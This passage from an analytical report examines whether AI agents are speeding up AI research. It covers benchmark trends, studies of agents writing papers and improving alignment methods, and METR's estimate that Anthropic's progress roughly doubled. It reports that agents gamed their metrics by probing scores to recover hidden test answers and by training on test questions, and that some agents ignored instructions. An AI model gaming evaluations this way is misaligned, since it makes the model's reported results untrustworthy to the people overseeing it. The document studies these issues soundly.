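Finally, making the code faster does not by itself make the model better. A company could use the time it saves for a longer run or more experiments, but the benefit would depend on what those added. Anthropic's test shows that Claude has become extremely good at one skill needed for AI research, but it doesn't measure how much better the next Claude will be.

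### How fast the scores are moving

PostTrainBench has the longest series of scores for the same job. The last column below shows how much of the gap between the untrained models (7.5%) and the developers' versions (51.1%) each agent closed.

| Reported or released | Agent | Score | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 6% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1% | 22% |
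| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 36% |
| May 2026 | GLM-4.7 with ANDES | 31.9% | 56% |
| August 2026 | Kimi K3 | 36.6% | 67% |

The first three scores come from Rank and colleagues, who ran the tests themselves. The last two are less certain. Wizwand's *General Reasoning Average on PostTrainBench* lists the May score, but the developers of ANDES, a system for running the agent, reported it for their own work. AnotherWrapper's *Posttrain Bench* (2026) lists the August score but no other results to compare it with. Wizwand also gives 44.81% for the model developers' own versions, which would make the remaining gap look smaller. That figure matches the one Yu and colleagues give for a single model, SmolLM3, so it is probably not the average of all four.

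The trend doesn't depend only on better language models. GLM-4.7 had gained nothing over the untrained models in Rank and colleagues' test, so most of its later improvement must have come from the system around it or a different setup. Newer models also don't always do better, as Wizwand lists Opus 4.7 at 25.3% and a version of the older Opus 4.6 at 28.5%.

Even so, the latest Sonnet in September 2025 barely improved on the untrained models, and less than a year later the best reported agent had covered about two-thirds of the distance, still with ten hours and one processor. I would be cautious about assuming this pace will continue, because teaching a model to answer in the right format is the easy part, and Rank and colleagues expected progress to become harder after that.

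Thickstun's phrase "minor improvements" fairly described most of the public results when he spoke in September. Autoresearch had saved 11%, and the best agents on PostTrainBench were still well short of the developers. The small gains in ParetoRSI-Gym a month later also support his description. Athanor and the rise in Anthropic's speed test, which was already public when he spoke, do not support it.

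None of these agents trained a model anywhere near as capable as itself, though. Athanor's agents learned from worked solutions that a stronger model had written, and they knew from the score of Alibaba's version that a higher score was possible. A company building a successor to its best model has neither advantage. The lack of a stronger model to learn from had already held back Meta's largest Llama 3 model.

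## Can AI agents produce new research ideas, or only tune existing ones?

Athanor's agents matched Alibaba's model using methods that other researchers had already published, so their result doesn't test the second half of Thickstun's verdict, that letting AI train AI has brought no "big creative leaps". To test that claim, we first need to define a creative leap.

Research involves at least three kinds of work:

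- *Execution* is carrying out an experiment that someone has already specified, which means writing the code, getting it to run and recording the result.
- *Selection* is choosing among known options, such as which published method to try next. Autoresearch mostly did this.
- *Framing* is posing a question or devising a method that other researchers then take up, as they took up the transformer.

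A big creative leap would be a case of framing. Novelty alone is not enough, since anyone can propose something new that doesn't work. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) counts an idea as creative only if it is both original and useful. It also borrows Margaret Boden's distinction between ideas that are new to whoever has them and ideas that are new to everyone. An agent that works out a known trick for itself is creative only in the first sense, but a leap has to be new to the field.

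It can take years to find out whether other researchers will adopt an idea, so studies of AI agents use quicker substitutes, usually an expert's opinion or a test score.

### Two unpublished papers

AI systems have written papers that passed peer review. In 2025 a paper by the second version of the AI Scientist scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give such successes little weight in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* A developer can submit many machine-written papers and mention only the ones that got in. Acceptance also depends partly on chance. When NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, had two committees judge the same papers, the results suggested that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

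Kirgis and colleagues instead used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet public, so an agent could not look up the findings. They gave the agent each paper's central question, then asked the paper's authors to review its answer as they would a conference submission. These reviewers had spent months on the same question.

One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be separated and adjusted by changing its weights. The other was how to detect when changes in the data make a model for analyzing tables less accurate, without raising an alarm over harmless changes.

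The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, they had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, additional credit for processors and full internet access. They could start other agents and send drafts to AI reviewing tools. People stepped in to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, to extend the deadline from five days to six and to ask for clearer writing.

The agents managed to carry out the work. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing and supplied code to reproduce their results. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues had polled in advance expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

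The authors still rejected both papers. On a six-point scale, the paper on personality traits got a 2 and the one on the alarm got a 1. Both reviewers gave higher marks for originality (3 and 2 out of 4) than for quality (2 and 1), so a shortage of new ideas was only part of the problem.

The agents' first hypotheses were reasonable, and the authors recognized some of their own early ideas in them. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small datasets, often synthetic or picked by hand, and dropped them after the first bad result. Because each agent had started with its most ambitious idea, it ended up with its weakest. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches in its first fourteen hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal signals were no use for building the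 alarm. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failed attempts can't show that nothing would work.

A good researcher might have started over at that point, but neither agent did, even with more than a hundred hours left. A separate reviewing agent, which saw only the drafts, never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the authors later raised, but mixed the serious ones with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also left more than half of their language-model budget unspent and ignored some of their instructions. Both papers exceeded the page limit, which would have disqualified them at NeurIPS.

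To check whether the software around Claude was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex. This agent found real data to test its ideas on, a significant improvement, but its experiments were again too small and it made no novel contribution. It also spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, leaving little to test its best candidate properly.

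Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the answers, and they may have preferred their own approach. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* discloses that some of the core team already thought runaway self-improvement was unlikely to come soon, though it credits colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute with suggesting the method. Kirgis and colleagues also disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity or just couldn't abandon an early conclusion.

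The study also lacked a human comparison, because no person attempted either question in six days. The agents fell well short of a good conference paper, but such a paper takes people months, and we don't know how far a person would have got in that time. People chose both questions, so the study tested whether agents could devise a method, not whether they could find a question worth asking.

### When agents had a score to improve

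The best evidence for the agents comes from Anthropic research that gave them a number to improve. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are.

In the experiment, the weak supervisor was a model with 0.5 billion parameters. It judged which of two chatbot answers was better, and often got it wrong. A student model with 4 billion parameters had to learn the task from those judgments. The researchers measured success as the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

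gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (student trained on correct answers − supervisor)

A score of 0 means the method left the student no better than its supervisor, and a score of 1 means the student became as good as if it had learned from the correct answers.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work that Anthropic considered among the most promising, and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents worked about 800 hours in total, whereas two people working eight hours a day for a week would work 112. The agents were also free to invent new methods, while the researchers were only tuning existing ones.

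People had done a lot of the work before the agents started. They chose the problem, the models and the measure of success, built datasets that were hard to game and supplied working code for the earlier methods. They also gave each agent a different, loosely worded direction to explore. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas, improved more slowly and ended with a lower score.

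Some of the agents' methods worked even though the researchers had expected that approach to fail. One method used the strong model's internal representations of the training examples to favor those whose labels agreed with the labels of similar examples. It recovered 0.75 of the gap, and Wen and colleagues call it "alien". Its parts are standard statistical tools, but experts on the problem had apparently not thought of combining them this way.

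The agents' methods did not always work on other tasks and models. The best one recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics but only 0.47 in coding, which was still double the human baseline, according to a passage from Anthropic quoted in Import AI (2026), Jack Clark's newsletter. The researchers tried another method, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the original task, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It brought no gain distinguishable from noise. They suspect they applied it badly, but they also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit quirks of the data and models the agents worked with.

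In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten kinds of bad behavior to correct, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of published methods, then spent up to 48 hours proposing and testing ways to retrain a small model. Each attempt got about half an hour on one processor. The score combined several benchmarks so that an attempt earned nothing unless it improved all of them. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

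For all ten behaviors, the agents' best method improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers also collected 30 ideas for seven of the behaviors from 28 people who had published on these problems. Each person had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took a little over six hours on average to do so.

Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison. The people submitted their ideas without seeing the scores, whereas the agents could revise theirs after every test. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and some attempts score well by luck. On three of the seven behaviors, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. Someone who could run the experiment even once might have noticed and fixed the damage.

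The agents mostly selected from existing ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on a published technique. But the human ideas weren't obviously more original. A language model that graded novelty gave the human ideas 36 for sycophancy and 41 for power seeking, and the agents' winning methods 39 and 42. When the researchers made agents discard proposals that the grader rated too familiar, the winning methods' novelty rose to 64 and 66, and their benchmark scores held up or improved. In simulated conversations, the more novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. The agents' conventional choices therefore seem to be partly a default that instructions can change.

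It is less clear whether a wider search produces better results. *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (2026) reports that, of the kinds of creativity it measured, breadth of exploration had the strongest link to performance. This fits Wen and colleagues' experience with assigned directions. Chen and colleagues found no such link, and their agents did no better when given a researcher's idea to start from. Those agents had all read a survey of human work first, so they may already have had enough good starting points.

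Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to building a successor, in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to correct an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated test of behavior, compared with 72% for the fully trained Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Sonnet was optimizing for this test, so its result probably looks better than it would on a different one.

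Selection also includes deciding which experiment to run next. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) tested this on eight open-ended problems in AI research, with a separate agent writing all the code. Claude Opus 5.5 was about 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert on each problem (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half as much computing for experiments to reach the same score. The papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study, by contrast, failed because of poor experiments. Opus 5.5 is a newer model than the one they used, but Sherburn's problems also came with a score, so it is hard to tell which made the difference. Sherburn counts picking interesting problems as part of research taste, but TasteVal doesn't test it.

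### Why a score helps so much

Agents with a score could find out within hours whether an idea had worked. This makes up for several of the weaknesses that Kirgis and colleagues describe. An agent that gives up on a good idea too early can still do well if it gets 150 attempts and keeps the best. It doesn't need to know what a convincing result looks like, because a program checks whether its score improved. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) calls the evaluator the one bottleneck that recurs everywhere. Training a model on its own output works in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers, and works less well where no program can.

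Agents working toward a score can also cheat to raise it. In Wen and colleagues' study, agents recovered hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. In PostTrainBench, agents trained on test questions. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents no benchmark to beat and found no significant cheating.

One way to extend the agents' success to open-ended research would be to have another model judge the results. The reviewing agent in Kirgis and colleagues' study was right to reject both papers, but it never saw a good one, so we can't tell whether it would have recognized one. For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI ideas based on their own papers. Automated judges agreed only weakly with the scientists, but a model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better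 than the leading models, which suggests that a model can learn some of this judgment. The scientists worked in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, so the results may not carry over to AI research.

Trusting a poor judge may be worse than having none. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that research on hard-to-judge questions could contain errors that both people and agents miss, leaving a company confident in a wrong result.

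Weak judges also make it hard to say how original agents are. From August to November 2026, 936 agents belonging to 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed each other's work. People chose the topics and budgets (Maier, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, 2026). Two AI judges then compared 202 of the studies with recent papers by people. They scored the agents' studies higher for rigor (9.02 against 7.00 out of 10) and slightly lower for novelty (7.05 against 7.45) (*Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом*, 2026). The novelty scores support Thickstun's view only weakly, because the gap is 0.4 points and the ratings came from AI. By contrast, *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which AI proposals for language research scored higher on novelty than human ones. The proposals were scored before anyone had run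 the experiments, so the study couldn't show whether the ideas were useful.

The surest way to judge an idea is to see what happens to it over the following months and years. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulates this by giving models the literature up to 2025 and comparing their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far short on concrete approaches. This is a good test of whether a model can anticipate a field, but it would give a low score to a brilliant idea that nobody else had.

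### How much do leaps matter?

None of these studies reports an agent's method that other researchers have since widely adopted, so Thickstun's "no big creative leaps" still holds. But most of the studies are only months old, and few papers by humans introduce widely adopted methods either.

One reply to Thickstun is that AI has often advanced through many small, measured gains, which agents are good at producing. Karpathy's "everything plus 20%" describes progress this way. By his figures, the cost of training GPT-2 fell by a factor of almost 600 between 2019 and early 2026. About 55 successive cuts of 11%, the size of the one autoresearch made, would have had the same effect. The actual savings came partly from better chips and from people's work, so the example illustrates how small gains compound but doesn't show that agents could find 55 such cuts in a row.

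Small gains can also run out, as they did for the LSTM once the transformer arrived. An agent that could only choose among known options might have gone on tuning the LSTM. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may not need good taste to avoid this, because if their attempts are varied enough, some will be both unusual and good. That is plausible when an attempt takes half an hour on one processor, but much less so for ideas whose value becomes clear only in a large training run, because a company can afford few such runs and has to choose well.

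This limit may not matter much for assisted improvement, since people can supply new directions while agents work through the measurable problems. A closed loop would need agents to do both. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work on leading models depends on open-ended research and how much on raising a well-defined score.

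## Is AI help now making AI progress faster?

Experiments on single tasks can't show how much AI contributes to the best models, because outsiders don't know which tasks limit progress on those models. The pace of progress is a more direct test. If AI has been helping for years but only a little, models should be improving about as fast as they did before agents took over much of the coding.

On November 5, 2026, METR published the most detailed outside look so far at whether AI help is speeding up progress inside a leading company. It concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the speedup. METR is very unsure of the size of the speedup and would not be surprised if it were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

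METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It had reason for doubt, because research tends to get harder as the easy ideas run out, and AI progress depends heavily on computing power. A marked speedup would therefore need a remarkable increase in something else. Mowshowitz adds that Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula Kwa used, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

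### What METR looked at

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the effort came to about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about 15 employees and went through internal records, which covered:

- benchmark scores, including those of models that Anthropic had not released
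- how efficient the company's pretraining and reinforcement learning had become over the years
- how much computing went into training
- the number of staff, and which of them had contributed to which advances
- lines of code, spending on agents and staff polls about the benefits of AI

The interviews covered only agreed topics, which excluded the most sensitive ones, and Anthropic withheld data in a few cases. METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyze the data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in the future if it complains about redactions.

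### What does twice the rate mean?

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which turns a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Both versions use item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for scoring exams. It estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so a model gets more credit for doing well on hard tests. In a common form of the method, the chance of a right answer is

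chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

where a describes how sharply a test separates strong models from weak ones. Under this formula, each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor. Suppose ten points triple the odds on some test. A model that gets 50% right would get 75% after gaining ten points, 90% after gaining twenty and about 96% after gaining thirty. The gains in percentage points shrink even though the model is improving steadily, which is why researchers prefer an index to raw scores for measuring pace.

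METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

As a made-up example, suppose Anthropic's best model scored 100 in October 2023 and the score rose by 10 points a year, reaching 120 in October 2025. At 1.9 times that rate, the score would be 139 a year later instead of 130. Anthropic would have needed almost 11 more months to reach 139 at the old rate. It therefore made about as much progress in one year as it had in the previous two.

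This doesn't mean that the models are twice as good or twice as useful. It also doesn't mean that the pace keeps doubling, since a company that went from 10 points a year to 19 and stayed there would have sped up only once.

The estimate depends a lot on METR's method. Bot Mutiny reports that the alternatives METR tried gave results from 1.1, which would mean almost no change, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, and METR offers two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, which would make a comparison across companies less informative than one within Anthropic.

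| Estimate | Times the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on Anthropic's index | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 (perhaps 1.3 or 3) |

Even a 1.4-fold speedup would be noticeable, since it would fit almost 17 months of progress at the old rate into a year. But it is much easier to explain a 1.4-fold speedup than a doubling without AI doing much of the research.

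### Was the earlier pace unusually slow?

METR says it might be overestimating the acceleration, for example if Anthropic's early growth rate, between 2023 and 2025, was unusually low. In the made-up example, suppose the company would normally have gained 13 points a year but gained only 10 in the earlier period. Its 19 points in the latest year would then be about 1.5 times its normal pace, and part of the apparent acceleration would be a return to normal.

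The kind of task is also a problem, because benchmarks mostly consist of questions with answers that a program can check, and training has improved AI fastest on such tasks. METR therefore limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks". A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that recent agents' solutions to programming problems passed the automatic tests, but the people who maintain the software would have rejected roughly half of them. If Anthropic's models have been getting better at passing tests faster than at doing work people would accept, the index exaggerates how much faster they are improving.

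The index could also make progress look slower than it is. METR found that growth on the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and that some measures of progress have sped up further in recent months.

Models are also nearing perfect scores on Anthropic's benchmarks. Once a model gets nearly everything right, a handful of ambiguous or wrongly marked questions can decide its score. In the example above, going from 97% to 99% would triple the odds of a right answer, which counts as the same ten-point gain in ability as going from 50% to 75%. But faults in the test can easily add or remove two percentage points. And if faulty questions stop every model at 97%, better models will all get the same score. Anthropic has added tests of its own, but these make the index harder to compare with anyone else's. According to hugobowne's summary on GitHub, most of the hundreds of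 benchmarks in Anthropic's version are internal, while most of its roughly 300 models come from Epoch AI's public data. Few results connect the two groups, so Anthropic's scores can't be compared directly with Epoch's.

### How much of the speedup is due to AI?

METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious rival explanation, did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic has been using increasing amounts of computing power to train its models, but it was doing so before October 2025 too. If compute grew at the same rate before and after that date, it can't easily explain why progress sped up.

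Several other explanations remain. Anthropic might have hired better researchers, had a few very good ideas, found better training data or run more experiments. Drawing on interviews, polls and internal data, METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and calls this judgment substantially uncertain. No experiment or published calculation produces the number. To measure AI's share properly, someone would have to watch Anthropic build a model without AI, which the company is not going to do.

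METR's 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. In the made-up example, a doubling raises the pace from 10 points a year to 20. If AI supplied 80% of the extra 10 points, other changes supplied 2, so the company would have managed about 12 points without the new AI help. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast with that help as without it (20/12). The same calculation with METR's outer figures gives about 1.2 if the pace has risen by a factor of 1.3, and about 2.1 if it has tripled. These figures leave out whatever AI contributed before October 2025, so the benefit compared with having no AI would be somewhat larger.

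This helps to reconcile METR's account with Anthropic's from three months earlier. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in its August risk report, Anthropic described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. METR was comparing Anthropic's current pace with its past pace, whereas Anthropic was comparing its current pace with what it could do now without AI. A company can work at twice its old pace even if AI makes it only 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI.

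The timing is harder to fit with a large role for AI. The index begins to rise faster in October 2025, but most of the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's engineers merged came in 2026. Models released in late 2025 had been in development for months before that, when engineers had even less AI help. The speedup therefore needs some other cause as well.

METR agrees that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and thinks AI's share has grown since. But if progress ran at a steady 1.9 times the old rate all year while AI's contribution kept growing, the other causes must have faded as AI's contribution grew. It seems more likely that the pace kept rising, with other causes contributing a good deal early on and AI contributing more later. The published data are too sparse to show which happened.

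An earlier acceleration shows that AI progress can speed up without help from AI. Epoch AI tested four measures of progress by fitting several curves to past results and checking which curve best predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's measure of how long a task models can complete, showed strong evidence of acceleration. Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's R1-Zero, seemed to be driving it. People had come up with a better way to train models, in which the models learn to work through a problem before answering.

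### Assistance without breakthroughs

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, and rarely by making contributions from start to finish. Bot Mutiny reports METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers described "signs of life", early results suggesting that such contributions could come soon.

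Thickstun's claim of "no big creative leaps" is therefore still accurate at one of the companies where agents are most advanced. But METR's findings cast doubt on the inference that AI makes little difference without such leaps. Research includes a lot of waiting for someone to write code, find a bug or set up the next experiment. If agents do most of that in a fraction of the time, people can try many more ideas, even if none of the ideas come from AI.

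In this report's terms, METR found strong assisted improvement and no closed loop. If METR is right, a company whose people use Claude has sped up, so Salvaggio's question about the "self" in recursive self-improvement is still a good one. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* likewise says that human researchers remain in control of the process.

Staff polls suggest a much larger effect. In informal Slack polls, people using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double the estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), people answered with little effort and a gain for one person doesn't mean an equal gain for the company.

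If staff had become 12 times as productive at work that improves the final model, the index would probably be rising more than about twice as fast. The bottlenecks discussed earlier, such as computing power for experiments, could explain some of the difference. So could work that nobody would have done by hand, like Claude's 800 fixes.

People also give quite different answers depending on whether they are asked about speed or value. Participants in a survey METR (2026) published in May reported a median speedup of 3 times, but said the value of their work had increased by only 1.4 to 2 times. Asked about the past, they put the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. METR has some doubts about the size of even these answers. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research had already asked Anthropic to publish the exact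 question in its polls, say how long people spent on it and, if it doesn't think the results mean much, either say so or leave them out.

METR notes that the interviews and surveys are consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. They are so imprecise that they would also be consistent with a much smaller effect.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public, and METR says it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of how quickly Anthropic's algorithms are improving, other intermediate measures of progress, and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it, and it published a table of the omissions.

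Readers get the conclusion but only the weaker part of the case for it. METR says the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

Zvi takes the redactions as a reason to think the real case is stronger than the public one. He has a point, since METR saw more than it could print and still settled on about two. But METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine it. METR's team disagreed, and the headline figure is the view of most of the people who worked on the project. So there is little reason to think Anthropic is keeping decisive evidence from the public.

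Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions on the day the report came out. In his statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries in full, he writes that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that describing what drives the speedup would give away commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about.

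That argument is reasonable for the details of a training method but less convincing for summary measures. A graph of how efficiency has changed, without the techniques behind it, would help outsiders a lot and competitors little. The company also had money at stake. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that it was preparing to sell shares to the public later in the month. It is hard to say whether this gave the company a reason to play its progress up or down, because fast progress may attract both investors and regulators. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks.

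Another gap, unrelated to trade secrets in the published text, is how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had planned to check this, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway through the work, before METR had reached a conclusion.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own warning line?

Anthropic regularly reports on the risks of its models, including the risk that AI will speed up research so much that people can't keep up with the consequences. Its February report argued that this risk was low. In its review of that report, METR (2026) objected that the argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial speedup well before research is fully automated. METR's later assessment suggests that this is roughly what happened.

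Along with that assessment, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research by then. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra went further after reading her colleagues' assessment. In a comment that Zvi quotes, she says Anthropic appears to have already passed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

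Disagreement about whether a threshold has been reached matters because the companies wrote these thresholds so that they would have to respond when progress sped up. If reasonable people can't agree from the same data, the company that set the threshold has a lot of freedom to decide when it applies.

### Why outsiders may see a slower change

Zvi thinks the unreleased models rule out the view that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. He grants that one could argue for that view from public models alone. Anthropic disclosed one of the unreleased models, Model 2, in August, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) described it as more capable than Mythos 5. METR saw scores for Model 2 and its successors, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

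Anthropic's estimates changed as more models became available. Zvi reports that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave a speedup of at least 1.5 times, and that the documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. Infobae reports METR's explanation that its 1.9 is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes newer, unreleased models. The rise from 1.5 to 1.9 in a couple of months therefore partly reflects which models are in the data, and a few recent points can change such an estimate considerably.

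A delay between training and release can hide part of an acceleration for a while. In the made-up example, suppose the company always releases a model six months after finishing it:

| | October 2025 | October 2026 | Gain in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best internal model | 120 | 139 | 19 |
| Best public model | 115 | 129.5 | 14.5 |

The public would see a gain of 14.5 points, or 1.45 times the old rate, although the company's internal models were improving 1.9 times as fast, because six months of the progress the public saw would date from the slower period. The public scores would show the full acceleration by the following spring if the delay stayed at six months, but they might not if the company held its best models back for longer and longer.

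The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi also quotes, adds that companies run their models with vastly more computing power than customers do. The same model may therefore do much more research for Anthropic than for a user who pays for every question, a difference that benchmark scores won't show.

However, internal scores also deserve some skepticism. Nobody outside Anthropic can test Models 2, 3 and 4, and METR did not have unrestricted access to them, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Many of the tests are also Anthropic's. Public models are out of date, but anyone can run them to check the scores.

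### Looking beyond test scores

Counting discoveries avoids some weaknesses of benchmarks, because a new theorem or a faster algorithm is useful whether or not it appears on a test. In one of METR's *Notes* from August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush searched public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had raised the rate. Such counts measure how AI affects the fields that use it. Only the count of algorithms is closely related to whether AI is speeding up its own progress, and the algorithms that matter most for building leading models are trade secrets. The evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report includes its progress on its own algorithms.

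AI companies' revenue is public, or at least widely reported, and it has clearly been growing faster. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in the first part of 2026. But he explains that this could happen without any company speeding up. OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic's about 10 times, so the combined growth rate rises as Anthropic makes up more of the total.

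Suppose OpenAI starts with $90 of every $100 in the two companies' combined revenue and grows 3.5 times a year, while Anthropic starts with $10 and grows 10 times a year. Their combined revenue grows about 4.2 times in the first year, 5.1 times in the second and 6.6 times in the third. Total growth speeds up because Anthropic makes up a larger share each year, even though neither company's growth rate changes. Customers may also start paying for a model once years of steady improvement have made it reliable enough for their work. Faster revenue growth shows that AI is becoming more useful to paying customers, which could happen with or without faster research.

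METR's study is still the best evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development, mainly because it uses both the pace of progress and records of how the work gets done. It covers only one company, which may be ahead of the others in using AI for research. Lorica considers the central finding significant despite METR's limited access, and that seems right if "about twice" is read as a range whose low end is a modest speedup.

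METR also looked for bottlenecks that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, new algorithms, or computing power for training and experiments. It found no significant ones and concluded that there is a real risk of progress speeding up further. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it says it is not confident in its current view.

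## Does a long history of AI help make a sudden leap unlikely?

METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled did not come with any sign of a sudden leap. People who take comfort from the history of AI helping AI could therefore say that the pattern has held so far. Their argument runs as follows:

1. AI has helped to build AI for years.
2. No sudden leap followed.
3. More help from AI will therefore bring gradual change too.

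Both premises are true, but developers used AI only lightly for most of those years, so the evidence on how heavy use affects the pace of research covers little more than a year.

The step from the premises to the conclusion is weaker still, because it depends on research speeding up in proportion to the amount of AI help. That assumption can fail if the remaining human work holds back the whole project until AI takes it over, or if better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI.

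### The last human steps

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do half of the work ten times as fast. That half shrinks from 50 days to 5, but the other 50 days remain. The project now takes 55 days, so it is only about 1.8 times as fast. The general formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the work that AI speeds up, s is how many times faster it makes that share, and S is the speedup of the whole project.

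| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speedup if AI is 10 times as fast | Speedup if AI is 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 |
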